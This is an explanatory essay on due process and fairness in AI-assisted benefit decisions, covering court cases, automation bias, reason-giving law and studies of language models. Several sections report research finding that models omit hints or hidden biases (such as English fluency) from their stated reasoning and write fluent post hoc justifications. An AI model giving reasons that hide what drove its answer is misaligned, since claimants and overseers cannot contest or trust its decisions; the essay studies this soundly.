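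Idaho let people look at their completed assessment booklets but not copy the questions and answers, and its hearing officers refused to admit the booklets as evidence. Judge Winmill held that these restrictions made scoring errors impossible to prove, and that a protective order, or releasing only the relevant pages, could address the publisher's copyright concerns.

The same dispute arose over the replacement tool. Its publisher refused to let participants see the manual that tells assessors how to score them, and ended its contract with the state's assessment company. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2023), Magistrate Judge Dale of the US District Court for the District of Idaho refused to let the state withhold the manual from everybody. Without it, she wrote, the assessment would remain a "black box" and participants could not effectively question the assessors. She encouraged a plan that would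 give people contesting a cut either access to the manual or help from independent trained assessors. Secrecy has a reasonable purpose, since someone who read the manual before the interview could tailor his answers to it, but the participants' lawyers were asking for it only after the interview.

Many people in Idaho would have needed help to appeal even if their notices had been perfect. Almost 39% had no guardian, and a service coordinator testified that none of her clients could prepare an appeal without a lot of help. A helper, usually unpaid, had to gather medical records, find witnesses and sit through a hearing of two to four hours. When a lawyer asked the programme's manager how the state made sure that people without helpers could appeal, she replied, "I'm not aware that we do anything." *Goldberg* requires a hearing "tailored to the capacities and circumstances of those who are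 to be heard". Winmill therefore ordered the state to obtain a commitment from a competent helper for each person before it confirmed a cut.

These victories have been slow to produce a working system. The state settled in 2017 and agreed to keep benefits at their earlier, higher level until it had a new tool, which it hoped to have within 24 months, according to a later order in the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page its lawyers updated in November 2025, the court had to appoint a special master in 2024 to help create one. Keeping the old budgets in place at least protected the people who had won from cuts during the delay.

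### When nobody answers the phone

A state can also deny applicants a hearing by not answering its phones. Missouri denies food assistance to applicants who do not complete an interview within 30 days, and it expects them to call in for it. One plaintiff in *Holmes v. Knodell* had called ten times in three days. The federal judge in that case found that callers could not get through and that about half of the state's denials were for procedural failures such as a missed interview, and ruled that this violated due process.

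Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026) used call records from the lawsuit to study how this happens. Their paper, *Due Process on Hold*, calls the problem "emergent arbitrariness", because no rule or line of code singles anyone out for refusal. An auditor who tested Missouri's eligibility software on thousands of files would find nothing wrong with it.

The standard formula for staffing call centres assumes that callers who hang up are gone for good. People who need food call again, so each abandoned call adds to the next day's queue. If *N* new applicants and *R* households renewing their benefits need an interview each day, and staff successfully complete *S* interviews, then in the long run the number of households that give up each day is

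*N* + *R* − *S*.

Each day, with 600 new applicants, 300 renewals and 700 completed interviews, 200 households give up. Redialling affects who gets through but not how many, so the queue favours people with free mornings and unlimited phone plans. Neither has anything to do with whether a household qualifies for food assistance, and a system that lets them determine the outcome fails the second and fourth requirements of a neutral decision.

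One of the busiest centres had 52 staff, and callers who got through had typically waited almost two hours. It would need 125 staff to bring the average wait below a minute according to the standard formula, but 194 according to the researchers' model, which includes redialling. The researchers also estimate that Missouri could bring waits below two minutes without hiring anyone if it shortened the average call by 75%, or with 50 more staff if it halved the length of calls. Their staffing figures are rough because the records did not track redials and they had to assume how often people try again. However, their conclusion that the standard formula underestimates the staff needed does not depend on the exact numbers. Making households renew less often would also help, since every renewal takes up an interview that could have gone to a new applicant.

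### Does a human really decide?

Agencies that use AI often promise that a person makes the final decision. The promise is worth little if that person accepts whatever the computer recommends. The tendency to do this is called automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed more of the problems it failed to flag than students without it did. Some also followed its wrong advice when their other instruments plainly contradicted it.

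*Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a guide for British public bodies, concludes from decades of such research that automation bias affects experts as much as novices and seems to get worse as systems improve. A reviewer who has just seen 500 correct recommendations has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. But the guide's survey of 35 reviews of AI in government found surprisingly little about automation bias among officials. It found some evidence that officials instead follow an algorithm mainly when it confirms what they already suspected. Some officials also had misgivings about a system and used it anyway, so an agency can't tell how its staff use a tool by asking whether they trust it.

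Automation bias can also make a decision unlawful. When a British statute gives a power to a minister, the minister or the department's officials must exercise it, unless the statute allows them to hand it to someone else. They also must not "fetter" their discretion by following a fixed policy without considering the case in front of them. Zerilli and colleagues think uncritical reliance on an algorithm probably breaks these rules. If the department built the algorithm, its officials have fettered their discretion. If an outside company built it, they may have improperly delegated the decision to that company.

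Parliament can remove the delegation problem by authorising computers to decide, as Australia's has done for social security, but such a law doesn't necessarily remove the claimant's right to be heard.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a benefit has legal effects. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to avoid the rule by having an official confirm each refusal. The case involved the German credit agency Schufa. A bank had refused someone a loan after Schufa gave the applicant a low score. Schufa argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender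 "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the applicant would have no effective protection, because the bank could not explain the score and Schufa would not have to.

By the same reasoning, a fraud score could count as the decision if officials almost always refuse the people it flags. But the judgment did not ban such scores. National law may authorise automated decisions if it provides suitable safeguards, and the court left German judges to decide whether Germany's data protection law validly did so. A score that only selects claims for a brief check may also not affect people significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. To show that its officials really decide, an agency will need records of how often and why they depart from the computer's result.

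### When review changes the outcome

Reviewers need time to check the AI's work. Referees using Nevada's appeals tool now reportedly take five minutes to make a determination. A referee may remember the hearing well, but five minutes is not enough to check a draft ruling against an hour of transcript.

Human reviewers also need the power to change the result. Idaho's hearing officers could send a disputed care plan back to the manager who had rejected it, but they could not change a budget or approve a service themselves, even if they agreed with the person appealing.

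Reviewers need good information as much as they need authority. They should see the claimant's own evidence, the reason for the computer's recommendation and how often such recommendations are wrong. Zerilli and colleagues describe simulated trials in which warning judges that a criminal risk tool was fairly inaccurate may have made them rely on it less. Making officials answerable for their decisions also seems to help. Agencies can also use software that forces reviewers to think, for instance by asking for their own conclusion before showing the recommendation. People tend to like such software less, so an agency that judges tools by staff satisfaction might remove this feature even if it improves reviews.

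The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, is easy to measure but can be misread. Suppose 8% of a system's recommendations are wrong, and two reviewers each have an override rate of 4%.

| | Careful reviewer | Hurried reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong recommendations corrected** | 50% | 10% |
| **Right recommendations overturned** | 0% | 3.5% |
| **Override rate** | 4% | 4% |
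| **Wrong decisions after review** | 4% | 10.4% |

The careful reviewer halves the errors, while the hurried one adds to them. If *w* is the share of wrong recommendations, *a* the share of those that a reviewer corrects, and *b* the share of right ones she overturns, her review improves accuracy only when

*w* × *a* > (1 − *w*) × *b*.

An override rate near zero is a warning sign unless the system is nearly always right, but a higher rate doesn't prove that the review works. To learn *a* and *b*, the agency needs someone else to independently decide a sample of the same cases, including those where the reviewer agreed with the computer.

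Before Idaho abolished the option, people could ask a human to reconsider the budget set by the state's software, and 62% of the budgets reviewed went up. Many people were therefore getting a figure that the state's own staff considered too low once they looked. This doesn't mean the tool was wrong 62% of the time, because the people who asked for a review probably had the worst budgets. The US District Court for the District of Idaho treated the 62% as a reason to doubt the tool, and the state could have done so years earlier.

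### Slow and biased people

Human officials often decide badly, as the differences between American adjudicators' decisions and the bias among Amsterdam's staff suggest. Applicants in Missouri lost food assistance because the state required them to speak with a staff member but did not employ enough staff. Anyone who wants a human involved in every case has to explain where the staff will come from and how long claimants will wait.

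Zerilli and colleagues go further, arguing that where a system clearly outperforms people at a task, the agency should effectively bar staff from interfering with its output. The inequality above supports them. If only 1% of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who corrects half of the mistakes must overturn no more than about 0.5% of the correct recommendations to avoid making things worse, and few people are that reliable at the end of a long day.

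This is a good argument against letting staff second-guess arithmetic, but it doesn't justify skipping a hearing. A program that applies an income limit perfectly will still refuse an eligible woman if her employer reported the wrong wages. When she objects, she is supplying a fact the software never had, and the system's accuracy on old files can't show whether she is right. Her reply should therefore go into the record. The program can then recalculate if only arithmetic remains, and a person can decide the case if it requires judgment or depends on whom to believe.

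An agency can also use its staff where a hearing matters most. An approval takes nothing away from the claimant, so software can approve clear cases without a hearing if no employer contests the claim and the law allows it. Federal officials say the law does not allow this in food assistance. The staff time saved can go to people whom the agency is about to refuse or cut off. It should not go only to those who appeal, because some people never receive the letter and others, like many in Idaho, can't manage an appeal alone. These are reasons to phone people before a refusal takes effect, even at $40 a call.

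A language model might reduce the waiting by taking the warehouse worker's account by phone at midnight, in her first language, and asking whether anyone else heard her request day shifts. That would give her some of the flexibility that *Goldberg* found missing from written statements. An adjudicator would still need to check the model's summary against a recording, and call her back if the case depended on whether she was telling the truth.

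## Giving the real reasons

If the adjudicator calls the warehouse worker back, listens to her and still refuses her claim, the written decision should let her see whether anything she said counted. It can do that only if the reasons it states are the ones it was based on, which is the fifth requirement of neutrality. A stated reason can be legally wrong, for instance because it relies on a rule that doesn't exist. It can also be legally sound but not the real reason she lost. Courts are used to catching legal errors, but it is much harder to catch a false account of why a claim was refused, and a language model can write a plausible legal reason for almost any result.

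### Judging an agency on the grounds it gave

Federal courts in the United States judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency relied on at the time, and ignore better ones that its lawyers think of later. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). Managers of a utility company had bought shares in it during a reorganisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them convert those shares into stock in the new company. The commission said it was following past court rulings on managers' duties, but the Supreme Court found that those rulings did not support the refusal. The commission's lawyers argued that its experience with reorganisations supported the result, but the Court would not uphold the order on a ground the commission had not used.

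The commission then reached the same result again, this time relying on its experience, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947. A claimant who wins on this point may likewise be refused again with better reasons. The rule is still worth having because lawmakers gave the agency, not its lawyers, the power to decide, and because an official who must state a ground before anyone sues may notice that it doesn't support the result.

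*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) comes closest to the fifth requirement. The commerce secretary planned to ask about citizenship on the census and said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights law. Internal records showed that he had wanted the question before he arranged for the Justice Department to request it. The Supreme Court accepted that an agency could lawfully ask the question, but it sent the decision back because the stated reason was contrived. Someone refused unemployment benefits will almost never have the officials' emails and testimony that the challengers had, and courts normally presume that officials mean what they write.

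### Arbitrary and unreasonable decisions

In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency's decision is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of opinion. The agency in that case had repealed a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts because it thought people would detach the belts, and it never considered requiring airbags alone. State courts apply their own states' standards for arbitrary decisions. Under a similar test, an agency that refused the warehouse worker benefits without mentioning the doctor's letter would have ignored an important part of the case.

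Canadian courts ask whether an official's decision is reasonable. In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), an official cancelled a Toronto-born man's citizenship after his parents turned out to be Russian spies. She relied on an exception for children of foreign governments' employees, but did not address signs in the statute and earlier cases that it covered only people with diplomatic immunity. The Supreme Court of Canada held that a reasonable decision needs coherent reasoning that the law and facts can support. A decision is not reasonable merely because somebody could have justified its outcome, and officials must give fuller reasons when a decision affects a person's life more.

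In Australia's leading case, *Minister for Immigration and Citizenship v Li* (2013), a woman who had applied for a skilled worker's visa asked a tribunal to wait while she had an error in her skills assessment corrected. The tribunal refused to wait, saying she had already been given enough opportunities, and ruled against her. The High Court found that this refusal lacked "an evident and intelligible justification".

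These tests work well against a scheme like Robodebt, whose central assumption had no evidence to support it, as the *Amato* orders recorded. But they mostly examine the written reasons, so someone who decided a claim on improper grounds and then wrote a coherent, well-evidenced decision could pass all of them.

### When nobody has to give reasons

In *Public Service Board of NSW v Osmond* (1986), the High Court of Australia held that officials have no general duty under judge-made law to give reasons. English courts recognise no general duty either, though they often find that fairness requires reasons in a particular case. In Canada, *Baker* (1999) requires written reasons in some circumstances, such as when a decision matters greatly to the person affected. For benefits, legislation supplies much of the duty that judge-made law does not. British regulations, for example, provide for reasons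 when a claimant can appeal the decision. British law also lets computers make benefit decisions, but Counsel points out that the Social Security Act 1998 presumes a human is responsible for the computer.

People have less protection at earlier stages, such as when an agency picks a claim for investigation. Legal Action Group, a British legal charity, notes that people often receive only the final letter and never learn that automation played a part. It says the Public Law Project spent years trying to understand a Home Office tool that flags suspected sham marriages. During that time the tool's criteria fell from eight to six, and officials did not tell the Project when or why. An agency needs to record its reasons when it decides, because the software may have changed by the time anyone asks.

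### Cause, explanation and justification

People often use "explanation" for three different things. One is the cause, meaning whatever made the difference to a particular output. Another is a description of how the system generally turns files into results. The third is a legal justification, which identifies the condition the claimant doesn't meet and the evidence that she doesn't meet it.

Suppose a language model reads the warehouse worker's file and recommends refusal, and the adjudicator agrees without looking further. All of the following could be true.

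| | What it describes | Her refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | What made the difference | Her uneven English. The model would have recommended approval if she had stated the same facts fluently. |
| **Explanation of the model** | How the system works | Its developers trained it on past decisions, and it compares the worker's account with the employer's. |
| **Legal justification** | Why the law permits the result | She had to show that she could not reasonably have stayed, and no evidence besides her own word shows that she asked for day shifts. |

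The justification might satisfy a tribunal, but the refusal is still not neutral, because a fluent claimant with the same evidence would have been paid. Explaining the model may help an auditor, but it gives the worker nothing to dispute.

An agency has to check separately whether the cited fact caused the decision and whether the law and the facts together support it, because evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A claim about cause concerns what would have happened if the file had been different, so one way to check it is to change the cited fact and see whether the decision changes.

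In a rule engine, what produces a decision is usually also what justifies it. If the code and the statute both set an income limit of $2,000, a claimant's income of $2,300 produces the refusal and justifies it. The two differ only when a programmer has misread the law. Nothing in a language model guarantees that they match. It can take a result from a score, an official or an earlier run and write a fluent justification for it.

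### Do models state what drove their answers?

Researchers have tested this by adding a cue to a question and, when it changes a model's answer, checking whether the stated reasoning mentions the cue. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 freely downloadable models that write out their reasoning before answering. Each model answered every question first without a hint, then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong option. One hint was that a Stanford professor thought that option was correct, and another was that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases.

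A separate model judged that the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's role in 69.7% of those cases. The figure ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and model size made little difference. The reasoning mentioned the professor's opinion 53.9% of the time and the model's own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. Those two results matter most for benefits, because a claim file often contains a confident opinion from an employer or supervisor, and a file on appeal always contains an earlier decision.

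Claimants would usually see a finished letter, not the model's reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but some of it may just be brevity, since the prompt asked the models to select one answer and did not ask what had influenced them.

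The percentages also depend heavily on the method. Scoring the same cases another way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Young found a rate of 74.8% for the model DeepSeek-R1, while an earlier study that Young cites found 39%, probably in part because the earlier study used subtler hints. An agency can't use any single number from such tests to determine how far to trust its own model.

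*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on tasks closer to benefit decisions: deciding whether to interview job applicants, approve loans and admit students. The researchers changed one attribute of each application, such as a name or the tone of the writing, and compared the decisions. They counted an attribute as a hidden influence if changing it shifted approvals by more than chance would explain and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

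The hidden influences shifted approval rates by about 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 points more often for applicants from minority religions. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it described the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Religion appeared in neither explanation. Every hidden gender effect favoured women and every racial or ethnic one favoured minorities, so an auditor who looked only for bias against these groups would have missed them.

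Two findings apply directly to the warehouse worker. Three of the models favoured loan applicants who seemed proficient in English, by 2.1 to 4.8 percentage points, and two favoured formal writing, by 3.3 and 4.4 points, usually without any mention of this in their explanations. The loan applications were synthetic, some edits to them may have changed more than the researchers intended, and newer models may behave differently. But a three-point shift would affect 3,000 people in every 100,000 claims, and none of them could detect it from their decision letters.

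Stated reasons still carry some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior on similar inputs, and argues that models' explanations do help. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations improved predictions by people and other models, though the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed the new cases. An explanation can help people predict decisions and still omit a small influence. A reader who knows that a model relies mainly on debt and income will predict most of its loan decisions correctly without suspecting that religion matters.

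### True reasons that leave something out

A letter can also mislead by giving only one real reason when there are several. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for American public housing with savings above the $100,000 limit and a home it could live in. Either fact alone makes the family ineligible. When asked to explain the refusal, the model Gemma-4-12B correctly cited the asset limit but did not mention the home. If the family brought its savings under the limit and applied again, the agency would refuse it again.

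A refusal can have several grounds, each a minimal set of facts that is enough for a refusal on its own. To be useful, the letter must cite, from each ground, at least one fact that the applicant could change. Otherwise, changing the cited facts can't reverse the result. In the housing case, one ground includes the savings and another includes the home, so a letter that cites only the savings misses the second ground.

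Arunkumar V tested 20 models on 420 refusals under seven sets of rules, three of them for American food assistance, public housing and student aid. Among 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, 37% were incomplete enough that an applicant who acted on them would still have been refused. The strongest models gave explanations that could work for 92% to 99% of the refusals with multiple reasons. But when a refusal had four or more independent reasons, six of the nine models tested with reasoning fell below 80%.

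These figures don't show how often real letters fail, because the refusals came from all possible combinations of facts rather than from real applicants, and the standard prompt asked for only two to four sentences. Asking for every applicable rule helped, as did changing the question put to a second model that checked the explanation. The checker passed nearly everything when asked whether the reasons were correct, but a strong checker caught the failures when asked whether acting on those reasons would work. *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a test of decisions under written rules, similarly found that training a checker on the complete grounds for a decision made it better at judging completeness, even among answers that reached the right result.

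### Should a model write the refusal letter?

Pasquale and Malgieri, in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, argue that it should not, at least when a score decided the claim. In 2023, they imagined software that scores disability claims by how closely their wording resembles that of past successful claims. A statement that a claimant can walk might lower the score by 50 points, or by only 25 if she needs a walker and can manage just 300 feet. Anyone can follow those rules, but a system that learns from huge numbers of files will add exceptions to its exceptions until nobody can put the basis of a score into words.

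An agency might then have a language model, trained on past rulings, write an opinion to go with each score. Pasquale and Malgieri call such an opinion a post hoc construct that fits the outcome instead of revealing how the software reached it. A claimant could disprove every sentence of it without changing the score. Pasquale and Malgieri add that writing is part of deciding, because a judge who tries to set out her reasoning sometimes finds that it fails and changes her mind. If a tool instantly produces support for her first impression, she loses that chance to reconsider.

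They also argue that a model only predicts the next word and so can't reliably identify the grounds for a decision. This argument has weakened, since the strongest models in Arunkumar V's tests usually identified enough of the grounds. The rest of their case doesn't depend on it, because even a brilliant lawyer who is handed a score and told to defend it will produce a justification that played no part in the result.

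Pasquale and Malgieri make an exception for approvals. They would let software approve the clearest disability claims without individual reasons, under regular audits, because nobody can rationally contest being paid. This could get people their money sooner. They report that among about a million applicants in 1998, 36% won at first and 59% did eventually, so more than 200,000 people waited for money they were due. Omitting reasons is sensible where no employer can contest the payment, though an approved claimant may still need to know the grounds if the agency later asks for its money back.

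*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) is more hopeful. The title refers to a new bargain between agencies and the courts that oversee them, following three earlier ones since 1887. Caputo says the letters people get now are often boilerplate that cites obscure regulations without telling them what evidence they lack. A model with access to the file could, at little expense, tell a disability claimant that her medical records did not show she was unable to do sedentary work. It could also list the jobs an expert thought she could still do and the evidence that would help on appeal. Caputo thinks such letters would expose more mistakes and focus appeals on the real dispute.

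Caputo accepts that a model may invent a rationale, and proposes that letters cite specific evidence. Agencies would check the citations against the record and use similar cases to test claims about what drove a result. Human officials also give reasons that did not influence their decisions, and psychologists have long found that people often can't report what shaped their judgments. Caputo concludes that courts should rely less on written explanations of AI-assisted decisions and more on proof that an agency has audited its system. Audits would help with influences that no letter reveals, but someone wrongly refused benefits still needs the letter to find the error in her own case.

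The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Caputo's sample letter reports what someone had already found about the medical records and the available jobs. A model that puts recorded findings into plain language, or into the claimant's first language, improves on boilerplate. Pasquale and Malgieri object to a model that supplies findings nobody made. An agency can meet their objection by recording the legal condition, the evidence and the finding on each disputed fact before it decides the result, and by restricting the model that writes the letter to that record. This doesn't guarantee that the recorded findings caused the result, since an official or a model can still write them to suit a conclusion already reached. But it gives an auditor a specific record to test.

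### Checking a letter against the statute

Whether a letter's reasoning is valid in law is a separate question, and software can help answer it. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a system that checks refusals and approvals in CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. "Neuro-symbolic" means that it combines a language model, which translates text into logic, with a program that applies the logic exactly. The system works in five steps:

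1. Software extracts legal terms such as "gross income" from the state's CalFresh manual and merges near-duplicates into a fixed vocabulary.
2. A language model, OpenAI's o1, turns each provision into a logical rule in that vocabulary and stores it with its citation.
3. The same model translates the reasoning in the agency's letter into the same kind of logic.
4. Software adds the facts of the case, such as household size and income.
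5. A logic solver tests whether the rules, the facts, the letter's reasoning and the outcome can all be true together. If they can't, it lists a small set of provisions that conflict.

One case concerned a man in San Diego who lived alone. He earned $728.11 a month at the retailer Target and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41. The county ended his food assistance because his gross income exceeded the limit for one person, which the researchers put at $2,082. The rule reads

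GrossIncome > GrossIncomeLimit → not Eligible,

and the solver found the letter consistent with it. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" and kept the same letter, the solver reported a contradiction and pointed to the provision on gross income.

They repeated this with 50 appeal decisions, each in its original form and with the outcome reversed. The solver gave the expected verdict about 98% of the time but was less accurate at identifying which provisions were at fault. The last column below gives its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the solver misses the right provision or lists irrelevant ones.

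| Subject of the case | Expected verdict | F1 for provisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Citizenship** | 100% | 0.83 |
| **Residency** | 100% | 0.79 |
| **Resources** | 100% | 0.72 |
| **Student status** | 90% | 0.64 |
| **Income** | 100% | 0.51 |

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla report that the solver's list consistently included the right provision. If it always did, a score of 0.51 means the solver typically listed about three provisions for an income case, which is still a short list for a lawyer to read.

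The test was easy, however, because few real letters contradict themselves as openly as one that says income is too high and then approves the claim. Each test case also depended on a single provision, and the framework can't settle vague standards such as whether someone could "reasonably" have stayed in a job. Because one model translates both the law and the letter, it could misread both in the same way, and the error could go undetected.

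The check can also pass a refusal that the law doesn't support, because it tests only whether the refusal is consistent with the rules and the facts. A refusal is justified only if the rules and facts rule out eligibility. Suppose a county refused someone for owning a red car. The published examples of the encoded rules state conditions that people must meet, and none of them makes owners of red cars eligible, so the refusal would not contradict them. Testing the opposite outcome would not expose the invented reason either, because the system encodes the letter's reasoning as a separate rule, and approving the owner of a red car would break that rule. A stricter check would leave out the agency's claimed rule and test whether the statute and the cited facts alone rule out eligibility.

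The San Diego letter also shows how little someone can learn from a valid justification. The man's wages were well under the limit, and he went over it only because the county counted his unemployment benefits, which he said somebody had told him would not count. The letter passed the check even though it didn't mention those benefits.

### The European right to an explanation

European law gives some people a right to the actual basis of an automated decision. In the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on February 27, 2025 that the General Data Protection Regulation entitled her to learn "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result,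 but not to give her a formula she could not understand. If the company that made the assessment claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs her interest against the company's.

The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible explanation written after the decision, so the judgment protects claimants against false reasons better than most administrative law does. But, like the rule in the Schufa case, it applies only to solely automated decisions, so it doesn't cover an agency whose officials really decide. It also requires an explanation of what caused a result, but not of its legal justification. An agency that told the housing applicants only how a change in their savings would affect the result could mislead them just as Gemma's letter did.

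Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that a person makes with the help of AI. Anyone significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can ask the body using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies to most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, including systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. An agency might argue that a model that only summarises files does preparatory work and so falls outside the list. Pasquale and Malgieri noticed a similar gap in the draft Act, which covered software that scores claims but not a model that writes the justification.

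Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on listed high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 at the latest. The proposal would also postpone the article that classifies systems as high-risk, but not Article 86 itself. Under that plan, an agency could argue that a claimant has no right to an explanation until the classification takes effect.

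## Treating like cases alike

The sixth requirement of a neutral decision is that it match the decisions in like cases. A claimant can receive an honest, complete explanation of why the agency refused her claim and still have a grievance if it paid someone else on the same facts. She can't check this from her own letter, because she would need to compare her file with at least one other.

Suppose a second worker quit the same warehouse in the same month. He had asked for day shifts because his mother needed someone with her overnight, and the supervisor had refused. If the state pays him but not the woman who left to look after her father, it owes her a reason that the law recognises.

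### Consistency, accuracy and rigidity

Consistency requires only that the same relevant record get the same result, while accuracy requires the result that the law and the evidence support. In *GT-FENG* (Feng, 2026), nine language models each answered 153 questions about state income limits for Medicaid twice. In 981 of the 1,377 pairs of answers, the model gave the same wrong answer both times. In one wrong answer, Claude Sonnet 5.5 put Oklahoma's limit for parents at 41% of the federal poverty level, which was Iowa's limit and had once been Oklahoma's. An agency should take such figures from its own rulebook, not from a model's memory. If it checks a model by asking the same question again, it will miss errors like these.

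Consistency doesn't require an agency to repeat a mistake either. If it paid the second worker only because somebody misread his file, that payment doesn't entitle the woman to benefits.

Rigidity is the opposite failing, in which an agency treats different cases as if they were alike. If the second worker's sister lived with their mother and was home every night, he might reasonably have stayed in his job. An agency that paid both workers without asking about this would only appear consistent.

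### A policy and an open mind

Under administrative law, officials should follow a common policy and also listen to the person in front of them. They need a common policy because inconsistency "brings the process of deciding into disrepute", as the president of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal wrote in *Re Drake (No 2)*, a 1979 deportation case. They need to listen because nobody who writes a policy can foresee every case. The ban on fettering discretion exists for the same reason.

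Courts have reconciled consistency with attention to individual cases by letting officials follow general rules if they still hear arguments for exceptions. In *British Oxygen* (1970), a British ministry gave grants for new equipment but refused them for items costing less than £25. The British Oxygen company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords allowed the policy, as long as officials would listen to anyone with something new to say. The US Supreme Court ruled similarly on disability benefits in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). It let officials use a table to determine, from a claimant's physical capacity, age, education and work experience, whether there were jobs she could do. Experts had previously answered that question at each hearing, and similar claimants had received different answers. But a claimant could still present evidence about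 her own abilities and argue that the table didn't fit her.

An exception made for one worker becomes part of the policy. If the agency accepts that a worker with no sister at home had to quit, it must accept the same of every worker in that position.

Two cases are legally alike when they fall under the same version of the law and match on every fact it makes relevant. An outsider comparing files can easily get this wrong. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions fitted no simple rule that the researchers could find. They read the records for a sample of these decisions, and every one had an ordinary explanation, such as a data-entry error, a charge in another county or a detail from the hearing that never reached the database.

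Missing details don't fully explain the disagreement, though. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. These were bail decisions, but using a single model to decide benefits eligibility is supposed to end the same kind of inconsistency.

### Ranking households for housing

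The political scientist Michael Lipsky called caseworkers "street-level bureaucrats" because their daily discretion determines what a policy does in practice. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do such work. It used records from 2021 to 2024 on 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people seeking homelessness services in St. Louis. A model compared about 40% of all possible pairs of households, and the researchers combined its answers into a ranking. To keep the records confidential, they used two small models that could run on their own computers, one from Meta's Llama family and one from DeepSeek.

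The models produced each ranking twice. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the agreement between Llama's two rankings was only 0.13 to 0.25, depending on the population, and between DeepSeek's it was 0.03 to 0.48. The rankings were also almost unrelated to the two scoring questionnaires used in St. Louis (−0.20 to 0.22).

Caseworkers' actual decisions were hard to predict. Among single adults, the better questionnaire ranked someone who received intensive housing help above someone who didn't about 69% of the time, compared with 62% for Llama, 52% for DeepSeek and 50% for guessing. For families and young people, neither the questionnaires nor the models did much better than guessing, partly because help depends on what housing is available that week.

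The mismatch with the questionnaires is weak evidence against the models, since critics say the main questionnaire is biased against some groups and oversimplifies people's needs. When a model's own two rankings differ, that is much stronger evidence against it, because no view of who is most vulnerable could justify both.

Wording seems to have mattered too. "Couch-hopping" and "couch-surfing" mean the same thing, but in one of Llama's rankings of families, "couch-hopping" carried more weight than any other answer, while "couch-surfing" had almost no effect, and in the opposite direction. This is only weak evidence, because few families may have used either phrase.

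In a separate test, eight mostly larger models chose which household in each of ten pairs should get the better housing. When the prompt gave only predictions of who would become homeless again, seven models consistently chose the lower-risk household, while GPT-3.5 nearly always chose the higher-risk one. Homelessness services in the United States put the most vulnerable first, but the prompt did not state that rule. An agency that does not tell the model whom to prioritize could therefore reverse its policy by changing supplier.

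### Contradictory rankings

In *Can LLMs Rank?*, a second paper on these households, the same team (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) looked for circles, in which a model judges household A more vulnerable than B, B more vulnerable than C, and C more vulnerable than A. No ranking can be consistent with all three judgments, so a household's place depends partly on how the software happens to break the circle. If each judgment were a coin flip, 25% of trios would form a circle.

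The paper reports a coefficient of consistency, ζ, and a measure of agreement between two rankings, Kendall's τ. For this many households, the share of trios in a circle is about (1 − ζ)/4, and the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. For the 698 families, that gives:

| Model | Trios judged in a circle | Pairs in the same order both times |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | 3.4% | 94.0% |
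| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B** | 4.6% | 94.2% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 5.2% | 96.5% |

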